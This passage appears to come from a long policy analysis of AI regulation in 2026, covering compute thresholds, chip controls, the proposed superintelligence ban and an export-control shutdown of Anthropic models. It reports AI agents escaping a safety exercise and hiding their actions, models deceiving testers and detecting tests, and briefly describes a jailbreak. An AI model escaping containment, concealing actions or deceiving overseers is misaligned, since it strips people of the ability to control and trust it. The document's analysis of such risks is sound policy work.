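Some projects may leave the country. The day after the election, Google's parent company announced a $15 billion data centre investment in Malaysia, though it must have planned the investment well in advance. In Sunnucks' *Data center diaspora*, the consultant Stanislav Kazanov predicts that companies will keep the centres that answer American users' requests close to those users, and that centres for training models are more likely to go abroad. If Kazanov is right, local bans are least effective against training, which people worried about uncontrolled AI most want to stop. Sunnucks also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that moratoriums could delay up to 45% of planned American data centres. This is best treated as an upper limit, since new governors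 may not do everything they promised as candidates.

Shortages also help companies that already have plenty of computing power. National Law Review notes that existing data centres are becoming more valuable as new ones get harder to build. A developer short of computing power could raise its prices or limit customers' use, then use the freed chips for its next training run.

### Limits measured in FLOP

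A compute threshold applies to a training run rather than a data centre. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model has extra safety duties. Other proposals would ban training above a certain amount. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four draft international agreements, whose limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. This thousandfold range suggests that nobody knows how much compute makes training dangerous. Sanders's separate bill to ban superintelligence would use a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

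Regulators can estimate the size of a training run in advance from the formula

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as DeepSeek's do, N counts only those.

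A model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) and 15 trillion tokens of training data (1.5 × 10¹³) would therefore need

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is just under a limit of 10²⁵. The formula is accurate enough for this purpose. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, and the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Meta's own figure.

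Reaching such a limit takes relatively little hardware. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, about 2,900 of them would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly four megawatts. The usual limit in the November ballot measures was 25 megawatts, so a town could ban every data centre above that size and still allow a training run that the European Union considers risky.

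### How better algorithms weaken a limit

A limit in FLOP stays fixed while researchers find ways to reach the same level of ability with less compute. If a given level of ability takes C FLOP now and that requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a developer needs only C / rᵗ FLOP after t years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) dates the familiar estimate of r, about three, to 2024.

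The newer *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less training compute. The compute required fell by between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper had few examples and calls the method "quite unreliable". The table shows how much compute the model in the worked example would need at each rate.

| Yearly reduction | Now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
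|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²³ |
| Tenfold | 9 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²² | 9 × 10²¹ |

After two years at the tenfold rate, a developer could train an equally capable model by running 26 H100s for 100 days. Inspectors would not find that few chips by looking for large buildings.

That is probably too pessimistic, because algorithmic progress has helped small training runs much less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP became perhaps 20 times more efficient over ten years, or about 1.35 times a year. An earlier estimate was that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over the decade. At the scale of large models in 2023, most of the gain came from one change, the switch to the transformer design that nearly all language models now use. Progress could therefore be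 slow for years and then suddenly make a limit obsolete.

Some researchers think this makes fixed limits a mistake. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, who calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argues that the link between compute and danger is uncertain and keeps changing. A defender could answer that even an imprecise limit can slow the largest developers, who have the most compute and usually the most capable models.

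### Computation after training, and models already released

A model can also become more capable without more training if it writes out a long chain of reasoning, or tries a problem many times and picks the best answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might take only 10²⁴ in one that does enough extra work on each answer. The paper found that none of the existing compute thresholds it reviewed put any obligation on the computation used to produce answers.

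*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a combined score, a weighted sum of the logarithms of the compute used for training and the compute used for answers. With equal weights, a model trained with a tenth of the compute of another would get the same score if it used ten times as much compute per answer. The score is a sensible measure of ability but would be awkward as a legal limit, because a regulator can add up the training compute once, while the compute per answer depends on who is using the model and how much they want to spend.

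Developers can also build on earlier models, either by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one or by fine-tuning an existing model, which means briefly continuing its training on new material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the usual cost of fine-tuning at less than 1% of the original training. A limit that counts only the latest round of training would miss nearly all the compute behind such a model, so a workable rule also has to count the compute used to train its predecessors.

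Open-weight models make limits on computing power much harder to enforce. Meta released Llama 3.1 for download in 2024, so copies of a model trained with nearly four times the EU's computing threshold are already on computers around the world. A new limit would not remove those copies, and somebody fine-tuning one at home has no reason to report it. Developers in the United States and China have continued to publish new open-weight models.

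### Smuggled chips, scattered chips and Chinese chips

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, and the results give some idea of how well wider controls might work. Smugglers have bought chips through companies in third countries and resold them. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. By the earlier calculation, 2% of those 140,000 chips would be enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

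Smuggling is also a problem only while the government wants to withhold the chips. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an improved version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers.

Training could be even harder for inspectors to detect if a developer spread it across many small sites. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. That comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the EU's threshold, so it was far from a frontier model. Training this way is difficult because chips in different places must keep exchanging updates, and ordinary internet connections are thousands of times slower than the cables inside a data centre. Large companies can get around this with private fibre-optic links between their sites, but these are expensive and easier to notice.

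American export controls can't block the chips China makes itself. In 2025 Huawei described training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. The American official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than the millions Nvidia makes. Lacalle reports that only about 10% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, compared with 72% to the United States. Restricting chips has probably kept Chinese companies from training as many large models as they would like. But it can't enforce a ban on training at 10²⁵ FLOP in a country that makes enough chips for dozens of runs that size.

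### Lowering the limit and tracking the chips

Supporters of compute thresholds would first respond to better algorithms by lowering the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a panel of experts that would meet regularly to revise the limit. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold without a new law.

To keep up with a threefold yearly reduction, a panel would have to cut the limit to a tenth about every two years, or every year if the reduction were tenfold. Each cut would subject more people to the limit. Sixteen H100s, which a university department might own, can do 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. Scher and colleagues accept this in their draft treaty, which would monitor any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s. A limit that low would need far more inspectors and would probably meet resistance from scientists who have nothing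 to do with frontier AI.

Restricting computing power might also slow progress in algorithms, but the evidence suggests that a good deal of research could continue. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated how much computing power had gone into 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models. About half would have been possible even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. The most demanding improvements need more computing power every year, so strict limits might slow progress more in future than they would have in the past.

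Supporters also want to combine thresholds with chip tracking, which would make smuggling harder. One method checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key that no other chip has. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal goes there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip sold to a Singaporean company had not gone to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away.

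A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025 would require some form of location check on advanced chips sold abroad. Nvidia has built software for this but wanted it to be optional, and has campaigned against any hidden means of disabling its chips. Millions of chips are already in use without a mandatory check. A location check doesn't show what a chip is computing, so regulators enforcing a limit on training would still need records from the data centre or inspectors with access to it.

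## Laws that would ban, pause or license advanced AI

A compute threshold only determines which training runs a law covers. Legislators still have to decide what developers must do and what officials may stop. Their proposals range from a duty to report accidents to a permanent ban, and differ mainly in how early the government can act.

### Six kinds of law

| Kind of law | What the developer must do | What the regulator may stop |
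|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans and report accidents | Nothing, though it can fine a developer that hides facts |
| Audit | Let outsiders test models and inspect records | Usually nothing, unless the law adds a separate power |
| Licence before release | Show that a finished model is safe enough | The release |
| Licence before training | Get a plan approved before starting | The training run |
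| Temporary pause | Stop covered work until some condition is met | All covered work in the meantime |
| Permanent ban | Never build the prohibited kind of system | Any such system, however careful its developer |

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a federal bill from Rep. Moran's office, would require certain developers to send reports to the Secretary of Commerce but would let them continue their work. An audit can find problems a company has missed, as when METR and Redwood Research found the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring, but someone other than the auditor then has to act on the findings.

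The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in 2025, has some features of a licensing law. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. They couldn't release a model without taking part, and would owe at least $1 million for each day of a violation. They would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. The bill doesn't require models to pass the tests, but it does require the department to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes with approval that the options include nationalisation.

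Requiring a licence only before release leaves a serious gap if the danger is loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a safety exercise, when more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents got out, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A rule about releases would not have applied to it. The owners of the Seabrook nuclear reactor finished it in 1986 and waited until 1990 for permission to run it at full power, but the idle reactor was fairly harmless in the meantime. A finished AI model is riskier while it awaits a licence, because thieves can copy it and its developer can use it in-house to build the next one.

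### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and licences. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar followed in the House the next day with H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

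An AI system would count as superintelligence if it were either better than humans across most cognitive domains or able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This wording comes from the sponsors' announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

The first test was originally much broader. Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed banning any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that this covered chatbots already on sale.

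The bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, adds evading shutdown commands, unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, also includes the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up.

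This list could have more effect than the definition of superintelligence. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and some models have deceived people in tests, so a court that read the list literally might outlaw products that millions of people use. Caleb Max, whose National Artificial Intelligence Association wants business-friendly rules, told reporters that some executives might say they had already crossed the bill's line, which would make the bill a ban on AI in practice. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Its effect would depend largely on how officials measured each ability.

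The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act, and a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. Until the secretary's department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. As The Standard describes it, the pause would stop a university from fine-tuning its own copy of the largest Llama 3.1 model. It might also stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous flaw. An exception for safety repairs would be sensible, but it would give developers a reason to describe ordinary improvements as repairs.

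After the pause, a developer would submit a plan for approval before starting work and seek approval again before public release. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Under Sen. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI, executives and outsiders who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Employees who don't make the company's decisions could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose the assets involved and face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as dissolving the company and cancelling its charter.

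A company that expects to earn trillions from superintelligence might treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but its chief executive would take prison more seriously. A threat to dissolve the company is less believable. After prosecutors won a conviction against the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, it collapsed and tens of thousands of people had to find other jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, and prosecutors have since often preferred settlements to putting a large company on trial. They would probably hesitate to dissolve Google over one illegal training run.

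The bill would commit the US government to seek international agreements banning superintelligence everywhere, work with allies and use export controls. The domestic ban and pause wouldn't depend on those agreements, and Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry object to this.

### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, urged the party to put a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda on "day 1". Casar had also said the bill should be a priority if Democrats won, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

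The bills are still in committee, the House one in Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate one in Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Both will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Friendlier committee chairs could then hold hearings and votes. In the Senate, opponents can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed. A bill that passed both chambers would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that the government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

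People who share the sponsors' fears disagree about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Seven weeks later, the alliance joined the nonprofits suing in a California court to freeze the development of new models.

Congress could also pass only part of the bill. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* lists the pause, the new department and the ban as separate requests, and only the pause is temporary. A ban on superintelligence alone would be the easiest to defend to voters, but it might not stop any current work, because developers could say that their next model was not yet superintelligent.

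Narrower bills have done better. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that in January the Senate passed a bill allowing victims of sexually explicit digital forgeries to sue. More oversight also has some bipartisan support. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills because agents had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov.

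### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei wants a law that would slow frontier developers without stopping them. The outline he published in November includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. It would also impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

The Sanders–Casar bill puts the burden of proof on the developer, while Amodei's plan puts it on officials. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, wants to start a three-month training run. Under the bill, it would have to wait until officials were satisfied. Under a power to block risky training, it could presumably start unless officials found enough evidence to stop it. If they needed four months to gather that evidence, the run would finish before they could act, so such a power would be of little use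 without early notice and good access.

The waiting period has the advantage of not depending on an official to spot the danger, but its effect may be modest. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. That would be useful for repairing security flaws but far short of the extra year or two Amodei has written about.

Anthropic has already adopted versions of several of these rules, so a law requiring them would burden it less than its rivals. The law would also ease the coordination problem for everyone who wants to slow down, because it would bind every developer in the country.

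### What laws already in force can stop

California's SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

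The definition of an incident leaves out some common worries about uncontrolled AI. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face break-in counts, because nobody was hurt but the agents tried to hide what they were doing.

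Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed that reading. Because companies write these frameworks themselves, a company facing such an accusation may find it safest to make the next version vaguer.

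In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to Boston 25 News.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless Congress overrides state AI laws first. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators first passed would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban, which was the act's only power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

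The EU's AI Act is much stronger. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

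The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order its developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict sales of the model in Europe or have it withdrawn. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, which had revenue of roughly $400 billion in 2025, the maximum would be about $12 billion. As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor California appears to have fined a frontier developer under these laws.

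None of the three laws expressly allows an official to halt a training run. The Commission comes closest to having that power, since it might be able to require changes to a model's training to reduce risk. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable, but each company judges that for itself, and Meta declined to sign. A developer could train a model in Texas, keep it off the European market and argue that the act didn't apply.

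### Defining superintelligence before it exists

The phrase "most domains" leaves officials a lot of discretion. If a regulator divides human thought into ten fields and a model beats people in six of them, the model counts as a superintelligence. If the regulator splits the other four fields into eight narrower ones, the same model beats people in six fields out of fourteen and is legal.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill attempts a more exact definition. According to CongressDocket's summary, superintelligence must be able to operate on its own for long periods, think better than humans across domains, and potentially modify itself to escape human control. Because a system must meet all three conditions, this definition is narrower than one with two alternatives, but it is no easier to test. Less also depends on the definition, because the bill orders officials to study superintelligence instead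 of sending people to prison for building it.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for restrictions on AI, has defended the other half of Sanders and Casar's definition, the test based on the power to overthrow the government. It argues that this test targets the danger directly, without requiring legislators to guess how a superintelligence would work. That is a fair reply to the complaint about technical detail, but nobody can safely check whether a system could overthrow a government by letting it try. Officials would have to infer this from lesser abilities such as hacking, persuasion and evading shutdown, which is presumably why the bill lists precursors.

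A workable law probably has to prohibit those measurable abilities and treat superintelligence as the reason. It could specify a set of tests and a score that triggers the ban. Developers would then know what was banned, but they would also have an incentive to train models that score just below the threshold. Some models can also detect when they are being tested.

### Who would staff the regulator

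Most of the people who can evaluate a frontier model work for a company that makes one. A regulator in the US would struggle to match their pay, because most civil servants there can't earn much more than $200,000. The EU's AI Office had around 125 employees in 2025 for all its work on the AI Act.

Congress could allow higher pay and charge the companies for it. It did something similar in 1992, when it let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug makers fees and hire more reviewers. Typical approval times fell from around two years to about one. An agency that relies on an industry's money may become too lenient with it, so the fees shouldn't depend on whether a model gets approved.

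Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, prefers proposals for independent organisations that would check companies' safety practices, according to TRT Haber. Such bodies could pay market salaries and start sooner than a new government department. But they would need protection from the influence of the companies they inspect. American aviation officials let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

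Inspectors also have to run the model on a lot of expensive hardware, look at its training records and talk to the staff who built it, because nobody can read a model's intentions from its weights alone. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, officials could ask for the weights themselves, and a government collection of every frontier model would be an attractive target for spies.

Staffing matters even more when the length of a pause depends on it. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, but opponents in the Senate delayed the confirmation of a director until 2013. If the Sanders–Casar bill became law, senators who wanted to stop AI could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm a secretary, while a president who wanted to end the pause could hire quickly and issue weak rules. "Fully staffed" is also a strange condition, because hardly any government department has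 every post filled.

People who think superintelligence could kill everyone may see an advantage in an open-ended pause, because companies could not resume training if the government failed to build a competent regulator. That argument persuades only those who already think the danger is very large. Everyone else would want a deadline, perhaps one that Congress could vote to extend. But with a deadline, developers could spend the pause buying chips and wait for it to end.

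### Speech, delegation and the courts

Max called the bill's penalties badly defined and probably unconstitutional. American criminal laws must give people fair notice of what they forbid, and in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law for being too vague. A limit of 10²⁵ operations is clear enough to pass that test, but a ban on systems that surpass people in "most domains" is much less clear. The bill does require recklessness for some offences, which should protect an engineer who had no reason to expect a system to become that capable.

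Developers would also say that a licence restricts speech in advance. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California accepted this argument from Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed a licence to publish encryption code online. The court withdrew the decision for a rehearing, and the government loosened its rules before a final ruling. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that computer code was speech, but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs because the ban targeted what the program did.

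That second approach suits AI law better, at least for training. Training a model isn't obviously communication, and the government would be objecting to the abilities it produces. A rule against publishing a model's weights would be more vulnerable, since publishing is much closer to Bernstein's case. National security arguments would help the government defend either kind of rule. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and gave substantial weight to Congress's fears about China.

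If a court did treat a training licence as a restriction on speech, it would probably require safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a state law requiring cinemas to get films approved by a censor had to provide for quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. A pause that lasts until a department has hired everyone it needs doesn't provide for quick decisions or prompt review.

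Developers could also argue that Congress had handed over too much of its power by letting a secretary change the threshold every year. The Supreme Court requires Congress to give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow, but it has rarely found one missing, and it rejected such a challenge to a telephone subsidy programme in June 2025. In *Touby v. United States* (1991) it even allowed the attorney general to add drugs temporarily to the list of illegal ones, which made selling them a crime. A secretary who lowered a compute threshold would be doing much the same. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill avoids the problem by requiring Congress to approve any new definition of an advanced system, but Congress might take years to do so while algorithms kept improving.

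Even a law that the courts eventually upheld could be on hold for much of that time, because developers would ask a judge to suspend it until the case ended. Since 2025, the Supreme Court has generally limited such orders to protecting those who sue, but this limit would help the government little if every leading developer joined the case.

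## Executive orders and export controls used against AI models

Congress has passed no law that lets officials block a dangerous AI model, but in June 2026 the Trump administration took one off the market in a single evening. It used an export control, which the government had previously applied to AI mainly to keep American chips out of China. The episode is the best test so far of how fast a government can stop a leading AI company, but officials were worried about hackers misusing the model, not about it escaping human control.

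### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, had found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) for Fable 5.

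At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter contained no details of the threat. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and by midnight it had switched off both models for everyone.

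An order restricting foreigners' access to the models cut off Americans too, because online accounts do not show citizenship and Anthropic had no reliable way to check it in real time. Blocking users in other countries would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners living in the United States.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration knew this and wanted to block everyone. It cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. That aim fits a complete shutdown better than a ban on foreigners, since an American hacker could have used the same jailbreak.

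On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It let certain "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 but left the controls on Fable 5 in place, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards, because the government had approved the people who would use it. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

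### The disputed danger and Anthropic's concessions

Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, giving the administration's account, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to either fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, a senior White House official anonymously told Politico that the government had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate before it turned to export controls.

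Anthropic said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that several weaker models had found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

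Anthropic wanted its product back, but it named the models it had tested, so other researchers can check its results. The government published no evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks", but he did not describe that evaluation (S&P Global, 2026). On the public evidence, the jailbreak looks minor. Officials may have had better evidence that they kept secret, and they were deciding in a hurry after a warning from a company that knew Anthropic well.

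To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's letter lists further commitments to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity.

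Some of this extended Anthropic's existing practice of letting government testers examine its models, which it had done for nearly two years. None of it requires the company to train new models more slowly. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, though AI researchers use that word to mean something different.

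### Whether using a model counts as an export

The June letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports, with immediate effect. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

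The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for the order because the order also covered Canadians and Britons.

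It is also unclear whether anything was exported. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights would probably count. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, and the weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

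The government has two possible replies. Rozenshtein points out that the rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer that helped somebody build a cyberweapon might count as technology. Officials could also argue that access gradually gives the model away, because a rival can collect enough answers to train an imitation, a method called distillation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the second argument, since the deemed export rule doesn't apply to finished programs even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

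Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. No court seems to have settled the question. Legion, a legal software start-up that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic complied instead of suing. Wilful violations of the 2018 act can carry up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would want to test a doubtful order by ignoring it.

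### The voluntary review

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that promised a gentler approach. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models".

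A developer could then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. The public might wait longer than 30 days, since the partners get the model first, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

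The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence. It also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that under a voluntary scheme, developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might not be long enough to find the risks. For people worried about uncontrolled AI, another gap is that the order covers a model's hacking ability, which could help it escape, but does not ask officials to find out whether the model obeys its operators.

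### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly. On 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to the consultancy RANE (2026). On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

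OpenAI had received a request rather than an order, but it had just seen the government take away a rival's best product. Kessler later made the threat fairly explicit when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

Several analysts therefore describe the system as licensing in practice. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, the journalist Lee (2026) thinks the delay of GPT-5.6 showed that officials were not singling out Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Conner reaches a similar conclusion in the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.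 He thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to decide when a president may restrict a model and to give companies access to the courts.

The comparison with licensing fairly describes how companies now behave. OpenAI submitted its next major model, Astra, for review in September, and Altman called the process "productive". But unlike applicants for an ordinary licence, companies have no published conditions to meet and no formal refusal to appeal. The informality also protects the government, since a judge cannot easily strike down a request that a company has agreed to.

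Nobody outside the government knows what would happen to a company that skipped the review. Officials might send another letter, or they might decide not to risk a court fight over their doubtful authority. The evidence for a licensing system is mostly one order and one delayed launch, so the system could gradually disappear under different officials.

### The undisclosed framework

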